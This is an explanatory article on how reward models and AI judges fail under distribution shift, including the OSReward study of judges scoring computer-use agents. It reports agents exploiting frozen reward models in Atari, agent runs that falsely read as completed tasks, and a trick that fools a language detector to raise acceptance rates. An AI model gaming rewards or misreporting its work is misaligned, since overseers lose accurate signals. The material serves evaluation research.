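# Reward models across domains: distribution shift and failures that average scores hide

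## What reward models, domains and distribution shift are

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another AI system. The score substitutes for a slower or more expensive assessment, such as a person's opinion or a check that the answer is correct. The output may be a paragraph, a solution to an algebra problem, or the full record of an agent using a spreadsheet program. Developers use reward models because people cannot judge outputs fast enough. For *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) spent about 800 human hours labelling 1,019 recordings of computer-using agents, and they wanted a training set roughly a hundred times that size.

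Reward models have four main uses. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model in training) produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy toward higher scores. In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to one question and the system keeps the highest-scoring answer, without retraining the policy. In data filtering, developers score a large pool of examples and keep the high-scoring ones for later training. In evaluation, the score is the end result, such as the share of tasks a new agent completed.

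A domain is a named part of the data. Domains can divide the data by platform (web or phone tasks), difficulty (easy or hard problems) or subject (law or chemistry). A reward model can be accurate in some domains and poor in others. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a reward model learned from and the data it has to score.

### Learning scores from comparisons

Most reward models for text learn from pairs. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, give it in its usual form. If r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x, then

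P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

loss = log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen)))

Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's chatbot how to return a pair of boots. The reward model gives 2.0 to the answer the annotator chose and 1.0 to the other. The formula then gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. If the scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69.

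The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so scores of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 1.0. Since both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, training doesn't determine how scores on different prompts compare, and a 3 for a piece of code and a 3 for a poem need not mean equal quality.

The averaging matters more for testing by domain, because the ordinary training objective gives rare domains no priority. Suppose 950 of 1,000 training pairs come from a common domain, where the model scores the better answer one point higher, and the other 50 come from a rare domain, where it cannot tell the answers apart. The average loss is 0.33. Making the model as good on the rare domain as on the common one would lower the loss by about 0.019, to 0.31. Widening the margin on the common pairs from 1.0 to 1.1 would instead lower it by about 0.025,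 without correcting any rankings.

### Outcome models, process models and prompted judges

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole answer. If a problem has a checkable result, developers can train the model without comparisons between answers. They label each worked solution 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the model learns to predict the label (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*).

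A process reward model scores every step of the reasoning. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), the reason for doing this is that language models can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning, which a check of the final answer cannot catch. Step labels cost more to collect, though. To rank whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores, and Lee and colleagues take the lowest, so a solution whose steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.90 gets 0.20. This method also gives a low score to a solution that contains a mistake but later corrects it.

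Either type can be discriminative or generative. A discriminative model outputs only a number. A generative model writes a critique that ends in "Yes" or "No", and its score is the probability of "Yes", often averaged over several critiques.

A judge is a general language or vision-language model that is prompted to grade something, without special training for the task. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges. They gave each one the last five screenshots of an agent's run, plus the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, and asked it to return success or failure. A judge has no reward-training set to compare new data with, so testers can find where it is weak only by measuring its performance on that data.

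### Measures of accuracy

The simplest measure of a reward model is accuracy on pairs, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the better answer the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, uses a harder format. Except for 102 questions with several right answers, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score. Random guessing gives a best-of-4 accuracy of 25%.

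A model with 90% accuracy on pairs can score anywhere from 70% to 90% on best-of-4, depending on how its errors are spread across prompts. It scores 70% if every error falls on a different prompt and 90% if the errors are concentrated on as few prompts as possible.

Other measures apply to judges that label runs as successes or failures. Success recall is the share of true successes that a judge accepts, and failure recall is the share of true failures that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two. Plain accuracy weights them by how common successes and failures are, so it can change with the agent's success rate even when the judge is no better or worse. In the full OSReward set, 43% of runs succeeded. Gemini 3.5 Flash had a success recall of 95.7% and a failure recall of 81.8%, so its accuracy was 0.43 × 95.7 + 0.57 × 81.8 = 87.8%. With the same recalls, its accuracy would be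 83.2% on runs from a weak agent that succeeds 10% of the time and 92.9% on runs from a strong agent that succeeds 80% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also assembled a set of 284 hard cases, about 70% of them failures. The best judge scored 69.7% on it, and a judge that always answered "fail" would score the same. Their balanced accuracy differs, at 69.7% for the best judge and 50% for the one that always answers "fail". Most judges in the study were too lenient. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task. Many of the hard cases were false successes, meaning failed attempts whose record reads as if the agent had completed the task.

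### Four ways the data can shift

The shoe shop can supply an everyday case of each kind of shift.

**New prompts.** The shop starts to sell headphones, and customers ask about batteries, but the reward model has only compared answers about footwear. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested a similar shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. In a wider set of experiments that mixed several kinds of shift, they compared ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which compute a score from the probabilities of a policy trained directly on preferences. The ordinary model won 52% of the comparisons on held-out data from the training source, in effect a tie, and more than 90% on data from other sources.

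Distribution shift can come from the answers alone. Suppose a shop's customers ask the same questions as before, but the shop installs a new chatbot that replies in long bulleted lists, which the reward model has rarely seen. Changing only the wording of answers is also a shift. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tests this case on paraphrased answers and on translations into French and Spanish.

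Reinforcement learning is meant to produce new answers. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty, weighted by a coefficient β, for drifting from the starting policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the result as an exponential tilting of the starting policy, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose one answer in a thousand uses a trick that the reward model overrates by five points, all other answers score alike, and β equals 1. The ideal optimised policy would use the trick about 13% of the time, so an error too rare to show up in a test on the old answers would become common.

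Collecting more labels on the starting policy's answers does not fix this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that when a reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, the best fit to the starting policy's answers is generally not the best fit to the later policy's answers, even with unlimited labels. The paper's method reweights the old pairs toward answers that the current policy would give, then retrains the reward model. On a summarisation task with a small model, the share of summaries that beat a reference rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model rather than by people. Part of the gain came from a separate change, which was to measure drift from the most recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the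 win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 71.7%. A stale reward model therefore seems to account for some of the loss, but probably not all of it.

**The mix of domains can change.** Last year one in ten questions came through the shop's phone app, and this year half do. This can happen without any single question or answer being unusual. If the reward model is right on 95% of web questions and 75% of app questions, its overall accuracy falls from 93% to 85%. Uneven mixes are normal in training data. Sun and colleagues built their own reward models from a pool of verdicts in which web tasks made up 37% and mobile tasks 10%.

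**The standard can change.** If the shop stops giving refunds without a receipt, the question and the two candidate answers stay the same, but the answer that used to be better is now wrong. Standards also differ between test sets. Sun and colleagues count a run as a failure if the agent gave a correct answer that it had not obtained or verified on the computer. A reward model that learned a laxer rule would disagree with their labels even if it applied its own rule correctly. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, pairs four answers with requests that each favour a different one. For example, a terse definition of armed robbery suits someone who wants the precise legal meaning, while a chatty one suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each request states the standard, which makes the task fairer than the refund case.

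Outside controlled experiments, these shifts tend to occur together. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker "teacher" model, then tested them on other preference datasets of the same general type. One reward model beat its teacher by 0.33 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on and by 4.69 on a second, but scored 2.61 points below the teacher on a third, even though its training method was designed to improve transfer. The datasets differ in prompts, answer styles, annotation rules and preferences, so the experiment doesn't show which difference caused the drop.

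### The 2018 agenda and the frozen Atari model

Research on reward modeling has faced this problem from about the start. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training a reward model on a user's feedback to predict what the user wants, then using reinforcement learning to train an agent to achieve it. They listed distribution shift among the obstacles. A reward model has to be accurate in situations the agent has never visited so that it can guide the agent toward good ones and away from bad ones, but learned models usually give meaningful predictions only on inputs like those they trained on. Leike and colleagues knew of no principled solution. They suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and passing them to a person, or widening the training data to cover every relevant case.

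In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine games without access to the game score. An annotator compared up to 6,800 pairs of clips per game, each clip under two seconds long. In most runs, the annotator was a program that used the true score. They trained the reward model and the agent at the same time, so new comparisons kept arriving as the agent's behaviour changed.

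Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent against it from scratch. This did not work significantly better in any game than training the two together, and it worked much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new agent found behaviour that the frozen model scored too highly, so predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. With live feedback, the annotator could mark such behaviour down as soon as it became common, and the researchers saw lasting exploitation only with frozen models.

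The standard for judging play also changed in Montezuma's Revenge. Human annotators penalised the character's death, which the game score does not, and this was partly why the reward model trained on their feedback matched the score poorly.

The severe failures occurred in three of the nine games, the three that the researchers had added because exploration in them is hard. The average over all nine would have made the problem look milder and hidden where it occurred. The same can happen with any test set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, notes that high accuracy on held-out preferences can coexist with systematic failure on a subgroup of prompts or for a minority of raters. In RewardBench 2, 160 of the 1,865 prompts test precise instruction following. A reward model could get all 160 wrong and still be right on 91% of the full set, which is one reason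 to average by domain instead, as Malik and colleagues do. When can a reward model have a good overall score and still fail on a part of the data that matters?

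## Choosing how to divide test data into domains

Whether a tester notices such a failure depends on how they divide the test data. A reward model that misjudges long phone recordings can look fine in a table of scores by subject, because each subject contains only a few of those recordings. The tester has to choose which property to divide by, how fine the parts should be, how to assign items to them, and how many items each part gets.

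### Which property to divide by

A domain is most useful if people can recognise it while the reward model is in use and can act on a low score. Platform meets both conditions. A developer who learns that a judge is weak on Windows can collect more Windows runs or send those runs to a human reviewer.

Some subsets of test data reveal a reward model's weaknesses but can't serve as domains, because nobody can tell whether a new pair belongs in them without already knowing which answer is better. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, partly from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. One such subset contains the pairs in which the voter preferred the shorter answer. A reward model called Starling-RM-34B agreed with 62.9% of all votes but only 39.2%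 of these, which suggests that it tends to score longer answers higher.

Dividing test data by platform also divides it by run length and by the evidence available to judges. Sun and colleagues report that computer-use runs take around a dozen steps on mobile and up to a hundred on desktop. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, judges' accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average but by several times that on web tasks, where the last few screenshots may not show what the agent typed.

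Harder cases tend to have less reliable labels. Sun and colleagues drew most of their hard cases from runs that their annotators had disagreed about, and deliberately included a larger share of failures, which tend to be longer runs. A judge's drop in accuracy on the hard cases could come from any of these differences.

Task categories differ in what counts as a good answer. In *RMB*, a benchmark of everyday requests, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write that people prefer concise summaries but not necessarily concise creative writing.

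The source of the items can matter even within one category. Preference Proxy Evaluations tests coding twice, once with Arena votes on coding prompts and once with MBPP-Plus, a set of Python problems graded by running each answer.

| Reward model | Agreement with votes on coding prompts | Accuracy on MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 63.5% | 44% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.8% | 74% |
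| Baseline that prefers longer answers | 61.4% | 31% |

Voters tended to choose the longer answer, while the working programs tended to be shorter. Which of the two reward models ranks higher depends on the source of the test items, so a score for "coding" means little unless the tester reports where the items came from and who decided which answers were right.

Reference labels may be wrong more often in some domains than in others. In *SeekJudge* (2026), an expert who had not helped with the labelling judged 278 computer-use runs from the same material that a judge receives, and matched the final labels 80.9% of the time. The same paper re-examines a different benchmark, whose labels come from a fixed rule. A judge disagreed with the rule on 71 runs, and a person who didn't know which verdict was which sided with the judge on 48. If such errors are concentrated on one platform, an accurate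 judge will appear weak there.

### How fine the parts should be

RMB has one of the finer published partitions, with 37 scenarios for helpfulness, grouped under 12 tasks such as translation and role playing, and 12 scenarios for harmlessness, such as privacy and violent crime. It takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and keeps only those in English. Fourteen language models wrote the answers. GPT-4 Turbo then listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have and scored the answers against them, which produced more than 18,000 pairs.

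Results for each scenario reveal failures that a single harmlessness score would hide. In the sex-related scenarios, some reward models were right more than 70% of the time while others did worse than guessing. All the leading models that Zhou, Zheng and colleagues compared by scenario were weak on privacy and intellectual property.

However, dividing the data finely leaves few items in each domain. RMB has 2,134 helpfulness prompts, or about 58 per scenario. The benchmark as a whole has nearly six pairs per prompt, but pairs that share a prompt tend to be easy or hard together, so the number of prompts is the safer guide to sample size. With 58 independent items, a measured accuracy of 75% could easily be off by ten points. Grouping the scenarios into the 12 tasks gives about 178 prompts per task and reduces the margin to about six points, but a task's average can then hide low accuracy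 on one of its scenarios.

Finer distinctions can also make the labels less reliable. RewardBench, the English benchmark that RewardBench 2 replaced, treats harmlessness as a choice between refusing and complying. Human annotators agreed with its labels on 89.1% of sampled pairs. RMB also tests whether a model can pick the better of two harmless answers, and agreement there was 78.0%.

A sensible compromise is to assign fine-grained labels, then merge small domains with similar content before looking at any scores. A tester who merges domains after seeing the scores can hide a low score inside a larger domain, perhaps unintentionally.

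Even a coarse division can be hard to interpret. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found a correlation of −0.57 between the helpfulness and harmlessness rankings of the top ten models, and took it as evidence of a trade-off. But averaging each model's pairwise and best-of-N scores gives rankings that correlate at about +0.67 across all 19 models in the paper's results. Selecting the best models overall tends to create a negative correlation, because a model that is poor at one goal must be good at the other to make the list. The data still support reporting the two goals separately. Starling-RM-34B, for example, ranks second on harmlessness and eleventh on helpfulness.

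### Who assigns the labels

Metadata is the easiest source of labels and usually the most accurate, since the system that records a run also records which platform it ran on. Labeling by topic requires judgment. RMB sorted its prompts by hand with three-way cross-checking, which is feasible for a few thousand prompts but not for millions.

At larger scale, testers use a classifier to sort test data into domains, and its mistakes make the domains look more alike than they are. Suppose a reward model is right on 90% of legal questions and 70% of medical ones, with equal numbers of each. If the classifier labels a random fifth of the legal questions as medical and a random fifth of the medical questions as legal, the measured scores will be 86% and 74%.

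People can also exploit a classifier's mistakes. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, studied a reward model that scores Hindi text higher than the same text in English. They set a separate cut-off for each language so that half of the responses passed. Then they wrapped Hindi content in English. An off-the-shelf language detector labelled 44% of the mixed prompts as English, so the lower English cut-off applied to them. The acceptance rate rose from 50% to 75%.

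### The mix of real use or equal numbers

A test set with the same mix of domains as real use shows how often users will encounter errors. A test set with an equal number of examples from each domain measures performance in rare domains better. Preference Proxy Evaluations includes both kinds.

Its 16,038 Arena votes roughly follow what visitors to the site asked, though Frick and colleagues sampled them so that the 20 competing models appeared about equally often. The votes cover more than 121 languages, but 55% of the prompts are in English and 2% in Japanese. A prompt can count as both hard and mathematical, so adding up the category totals would count some prompts more than once.

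The other part of the benchmark takes about 510 prompts from each of five existing tests, which cover general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. For every prompt, one language model wrote 32 answers. Frick and colleagues generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct. They then formed pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, so half of the paired answers are correct in every domain.

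When the budget allows only one test set, it is usually better to include equal numbers of items from each domain. The tester can later weight the domain scores by their shares of real use, but weighting can't compensate for having only a dozen items in a rare domain. The weighted result is still accurate only to the extent that the test items resemble real ones.

### Separating properties that vary together

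Two properties are confounded when they vary together, so a difference in scores could come from either. Platform and length are likely to be confounded. The invented figures below show how many runs a judge labelled correctly.

| Invented example | Short runs | Long runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | 144 of 160 (90%) | 28 of 40 (70%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |
| Desktop | 36 of 40 (90%) | 112 of 160 (70%) | 148 of 200 (74%) |

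The judge's accuracy is 12 points lower on desktop only because desktop has more long runs. At each length, its accuracy is the same on both platforms. Matching the platforms on length also removes the gap. If the tester picks 40 short and 40 long runs from each platform, the judge's accuracy is 80% on both. Splitting the runs by both platform and length, as in the table, has the advantage of using all 400 runs.

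Both comparisons are useful. Desktop users really would encounter more errors, so the 12-point gap is the right figure for deciding how far to trust the judge on desktop runs. The developer can use the comparison at equal length to decide what to repair. In this case, adding short desktop runs to the training data probably wouldn't help much.

The share of failures can produce a false platform gap in the same way. Comparing success recall and failure recall separately removes that problem. Length is harder to control for, because a failing agent may keep trying and lengthen the run. Long mobile runs might then be mostly failures, while long desktop runs include many ordinary successes. A tester would have to split the runs by platform, length and outcome, which makes eight groups with fewer runs in each.

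Crossing two ways of dividing the data can also reveal a pattern that cancels out in the averages. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) had models pick the better of two translations. From sets of five human-rated translations, they made easy pairs from the best and worst and hard pairs from the middle three. GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 78% for translations into German and 79% for those from German. It did better into German on easy pairs (95% against 87%) but worse on hard pairs (61% against 71%). Each of these four scores is based on 100 pairs, so the hard-pair gap could be chance, and six of the ten leading models showed no such reversal.

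Sometimes the data don't allow the comparison. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) covers 27 languages and four tasks, but only Hausa and Swahili appear in all four tasks. The study also sorts languages into four groups by how well resourced they are, and Hausa and Swahili are the only languages in one of those groups. If that group scored differently from the others, the cause could be the languages or the mix of tasks.

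### Using the same items in every language

Translation avoids this problem because the tester can keep the items the same and change only the language. Gureja and colleagues used Google Translate to translate about 2,870 RewardBench items into 23 languages. People checked the translations, and the team removed items that depend on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon".

Every model scored lower on the translations than in English. Prompted judges lost about 3% on average, while trained reward models that output a number lost more than 8%. GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged only from 81.9% in Persian to 85.2% in French. The reward model Tülu 2.5 13B averaged 66.9%, with 75.2% in Portuguese and 56.3% in Hindi. *CroCo* (2026) reports newer models that beat these baselines, so the figures are more useful for showing the size of the gaps than for ranking current models.

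Splitting the results by task as well as by language shows where the loss occurs. URM Llama 3.1 8B lost 20.8 points on ordinary chat but only 3.4 on safety. A developer who saw only its average for each language might collect the wrong kind of data.

On the Arena votes, by contrast, Athene-RM-70B agreed with 65.5% of votes on English prompts and 67.9% on the rest. But the users, questions, answers and style that voters rewarded all differ between languages in this data. The baseline that prefers longer answers agreed with 67.4% of Spanish votes and 50.0% of Italian ones, although the Italian percentages imply only 86 decided votes. A reward model that favors longer answers could therefore score higher in Spanish than in Italian without understanding Spanish any better.

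The quality of the translated text is a confounder in translated test data. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker system, scores fell by one to three points. Native speakers at first agreed with 80% to 87% of the labels in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. Agreement later rose to 94% to 98%, but these figures aren't an independent check because the team had by then discussed disputed cases with the annotators and changed some labels.

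Translated questions may also differ from what native speakers would ask. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) therefore tests on both translated and native-speaker data. Another benchmark, MM-Eval, has a subset covering 122 languages, according to *mR3* (2025), but it doesn't repeat the same items across languages, which makes direct comparison harder.

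*Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) extended the same-item method to questions about images and charts, with more than 60,000 pairs in 25 languages. On the general image questions, GPT-5 scored between 80.6% and 82.5% in every language, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranged from 51.9% in Kazakh to 58.7% in Greek. The paper describes some cheaper models as performing well in English but collapsing in other languages. The weakest commercial model it tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, doesn't fit that description, because it scored about as low in English (40.2%) as it did overall (40.8%). Without the English scores, a reader could easily mistake a generally weak judge for one with a language problem.

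A tester who measures only accuracy on pairs can miss gaps between languages, even when the items are the same in each. Zhou, Resck and colleagues scored RewardBench items and their translations, and accepted responses that scored above a single cut-off used for all languages. On the safety items, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian, but it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Machine translation could explain part of the difference, since only the English text is original. For one loaded question about free speech, the model ranked the better answer first in both languages, but the worse answer scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

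## Testing judges across software platforms and source websites

A gap between a judge's scores on two platforms is harder to interpret than a gap between two languages, because a tester can translate the same question into 23 languages but can't transfer the same agent run from a phone to a Windows desktop. OSReward, which Sun and colleagues released in July 2026, is the broadest attempt to measure gaps between platforms. Its 1,019 runs come from agents working on websites, Android phones, Ubuntu and Windows.

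### How people labelled the runs

Most web tasks ran on live websites. For the other platforms, the team set up machines with ordinary applications, files and accounts. Annotators wrote about 1,500 instructions, and other annotators screened them for ambiguity and kept about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models then attempted the tasks. An automatic filter removed runs that broke down for technical reasons, such as a website blocking the browser, leaving 1,128 runs.

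Three annotators independently labelled each run after reviewing all of its screenshots, reasoning and actions. All three agreed on 75% of runs. Two senior reviewers discussed the other 282 and decided each label together. The team then dropped 109 runs that still had quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures.

This process helps the platform comparison because people applied the same standard on every platform. Many other agent benchmarks take their labels from programs called checkers, which apply a separate fixed rule to each task.

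### Accuracy on the full set and the hard cases

Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest accuracy of the 27 judges, 89.7%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 followed at 89.5%, and Qwen3-VL-30B came last at 69.4%. The order at the top depends on the metric, since Claude Opus 4.6 leads on balanced accuracy. Sun and colleagues say that a judge whose verdicts will train an agent is commonly required to reach about 90%, so the best judges look nearly good enough.

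Judges did much worse on the hard cases. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, no better than always answering "fail", and the average judge scored 52%. Reviewers corrected 18 labels while picking these 284 runs from 373 candidates.

Subtracting the hard cases from the full set gives the judges' scores on the other 735 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 105 errors in total, 86 of them on hard cases, so it was right on 97% of the other runs. The average judge was right on 96% of them. The full-set score therefore depends heavily on the share of hard runs. If half the runs were hard instead of 28%, Claude Opus 4.8 would score about 84% with the same accuracy on each type of run.

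A developer who chose a judge by its average accuracy on the full set could easily pick the wrong one. Gemini 3 Flash costs about $2 to run on the full set, and GPT-5.5 costs about $45. Their accuracy differs by 2.5 points on the full set and by 10.3 points on the hard cases.

Separating the two recalls shows which way each judge errs:

| Judge | Success recall, full set | Failure recall, full set | Success recall, hard cases | Failure recall, hard cases |
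|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

The judges were generally lenient, though GPT-5.2 was an exception. Across all judges, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one, and the ratio was still about two to one among the strongest judges. Qwen3-VL-30B caught only 3 of the 198 hard failures.

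### Which platforms are hardest to judge

On the hard cases, the judges' average accuracy was lowest on Windows and highest on mobile. Only 105 of the 1,019 runs in the full set are on Windows, so if a judge's accuracy there fell by 20 points, its overall accuracy would fall by only about two points.

The small number of Windows runs also makes the finding less certain. If Windows runs make up the same share of the hard cases as of the full set, about 29 of the hard cases are Windows runs, and each one moves a judge's Windows score by more than three points. Averaging over 27 judges doesn't solve this, since they all judged the same runs.

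Windows may also be hard for judges because of factors that aren't specific to it, such as the length of desktop runs. The types of failure may also differ between platforms. Sun and colleagues found that judges had more trouble catching failures in which the agent misread the screen or clicked the wrong place than failures of planning, which are visible in the agent's text. A larger share of failures on Windows would also lower the scores of lenient judges.

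Sun and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran judges on three existing benchmarks, each with its own checkers: AndroidWorld for phones, WebArena for websites and OSWorld for the Ubuntu desktop. The best judges agreed with the checkers on nearly 90% of mobile runs, at least about 84% of web runs and well under 90% of desktop runs. In a pilot study, even the best judges had disagreed with the checkers on roughly a quarter of desktop runs. Every judge agreed with the checkers most on mobile and least on desktop, and agreement varied far more by platform than by judge.

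These figures measure agreement with a checker, whereas the 89.7% on the full set measures accuracy against human labels. Checkers make mistakes, which can be measured on AgentRewardBench, a set of human-labeled web-agent runs that Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues published in 2025. According to *SeekJudge*, 83.8% of the runs the checkers accepted were true successes, but the checkers accepted only 55.9% of all true successes.

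Suppose that 300 of 1,000 web runs truly succeeded. Checkers with those error rates would accept 168 of them, miss 132 and wrongly accept 32 failures. A perfect judge would disagree with the checkers on 164 runs and agree on about 84%, which is roughly the agreement the best judges reach on WebArena. The two benchmarks contain different web tasks, so the calculation doesn't prove that checker errors cause the six-point shortfall on WebArena, but they could account for all of it.

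Checker errors can't easily explain the human-labelled results, though. Judges did best on mobile and worst on a desktop system whether they were scored against human labels or checkers, so it's fairly likely that desktop runs really are harder to judge than phone runs. The size of the gap is much less certain, because tasks and run lengths still differ between platforms.

Run length appears to matter a good deal. On OSWorld, with results pooled over eight judges, agreement with the checkers fell from 0.76 to 0.57 once runs passed 16 steps, while the false-positive rate rose from 0.20 to 0.37. If that rate is a share of all runs, which fits the paper's statement that 88% of errors were false positives, extra false acceptances account for 17 of the 19 points of lost agreement. Sun and colleagues attribute the fall to the judges seeing only the last five screenshots, which often can't confirm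 that an agent completed a long task. The checkers could also be less reliable on long tasks, which agreement figures alone can't rule out.

### Why judges accept false successes

In one false success from OSReward, the task required the agent to run "git status". The command never appears in the record, but the agent's account reads as if it had completed the task. In another, the agent chose a documentary dated 2017 on the screen and presented it as recently popular.

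Sun and colleagues argue that judges accept such runs because they follow the agent's own account more than the screenshots. To test what drives a verdict, they changed one part of the judge's input at a time:

| Change to the judge's input | Effect on accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| A different choice of screenshots | under half a point | 5–7% |
| Agent's reasoning removed, actions kept | −1.8 points | 11.6% |
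| Agent's reasoning and actions both removed | −7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Same input, judged again with random sampling | stable | 6–9% |

The last row gives the level of noise, which is how many verdicts change when the judge is asked again. Changing the screenshots altered no more verdicts than that, but removing the text altered about three times as many, so judges clearly depend on the text.

It is harder to say whether the text also causes the false acceptances. The list of actions contains useful evidence, such as what the agent typed into a form, so even a good judge should do worse without it. Removing only the agent's reasoning comes closer to testing whether the text misleads judges. If the reasoning misleads them about failed runs, removing it should improve failure recall. Accuracy fell slightly when it was removed, but failure recall could still have risen if a larger fall in success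 recall outweighed it. A more direct test would change only the agent's closing claim in a failed run.

Judges can be lenient even when they never see the agent's text, so that text can't be the only cause of leniency. *CUARewardBench* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) gave judges only the instruction and the screenshots from 272 human-labelled Ubuntu runs. With one prompt, all six models tested accepted a larger share of the successful runs than they rejected of the failed ones. The best of them, GLM-4.5V, accepted 92.8% of successes and rejected 70.7% of failures.

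The wording of the prompt also affects how lenient judges are. A second prompt in *CUARewardBench* told judges to be cautious and to count a missing confirmation screen as an error. With it, GLM-4.5V's success recall fell to 77.0% and its failure recall rose to 83.5%, and four of the other five models also became stricter on failures than on successes. Sun and colleagues used one prompt for all 27 judges, so some of the leniency they measured may come from that prompt, although it already warned that the agent's history might wrongly claim success. They suggest telling judges to verify completion explicitly, which would probably catch more false successes but might also reject more real ones.

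There is only weak evidence that showing the judge more screenshots helps with long runs. Sun and colleagues varied the number from one to sixteen for five judges and found no trend, with each judge's accuracy moving by two or three points. An experiment in *SeekJudge* suggests that extra screenshots can distract the judge. It used 123 runs in which a single screenshot was enough to decide the outcome, and always included that screenshot. Adding other screenshots from the same run reduced precision, the share of accepted runs that had truly succeeded, from 56% to 45%. Adding the same amount of image noise didn't make the judge worse. The experiment used one small model, so it may exaggerate the problem for better judges. Still, extra screenshots can both supply missing evidence and distract from the evidence already there, and these effects could cancel out in an average, which would explain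 the lack of a trend.

### Voting and longer reasoning

The top judges in OSReward tend to fail on the same hard runs, which limits how many mistakes a majority vote can correct. They agree with one another at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A majority vote of three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, at several times the cost. Longer reasoning helped the weakest judge tested by 2.8 points and the strongest by 0.4.

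Sun and colleagues also report that for 99% of runs, at least one judge in the pool gave the right verdict. They take this as a sign that weighting judges by confidence could do better than a vote. But the 99% figure is weak evidence for that, because a pool of two judges, one that always accepts and one that always rejects, would reach 100% without looking at any run. Some of the 27 judges accept almost every run.

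*CUARewardBench* recommends an ensemble, but its results for ordinary majority votes agree with the earlier finding on voting. A majority of three judge-and-prompt combinations reached 83.1% accuracy, against 82.0% for the best single combination. The gain was larger when the ensemble could decline to answer. When it gave a verdict only if all three votes matched, 89.8% of its acceptances and 93.3% of its rejections were correct.

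The published rates imply that the unanimous system decided only 178 of the 272 runs, leaving 94 without a verdict. That may be acceptable for choosing training examples, and Sun and colleagues used agreement between judges in a similar way to build training data for their OS-Shepherd reward models. But when testing by domain, if the undecided runs come mainly from one application, the accuracy on decided runs will look good even though most of that application's runs have no verdict. Lin, Tan and colleagues list biased filtering of this kind among their open questions.

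### Differences between applications on one platform

Even within a single platform, judges can do well in some domains and poorly in others. The *CUARewardBench* runs all come from OSWorld and fall into ten groups, nine for particular kinds of software and one for tasks that involve several applications. Every run has fewer than 25 steps, and the set excludes tasks that no agent or nearly every agent solved. Very long runs and extremely easy or hard tasks therefore can't explain the differences between groups.

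The published counts and error rates are enough to calculate GLM-4.5V's accuracy in each group under both prompts. Six of the results are below.

| Group | Runs | Accuracy, looser prompt | Accuracy, stricter prompt |
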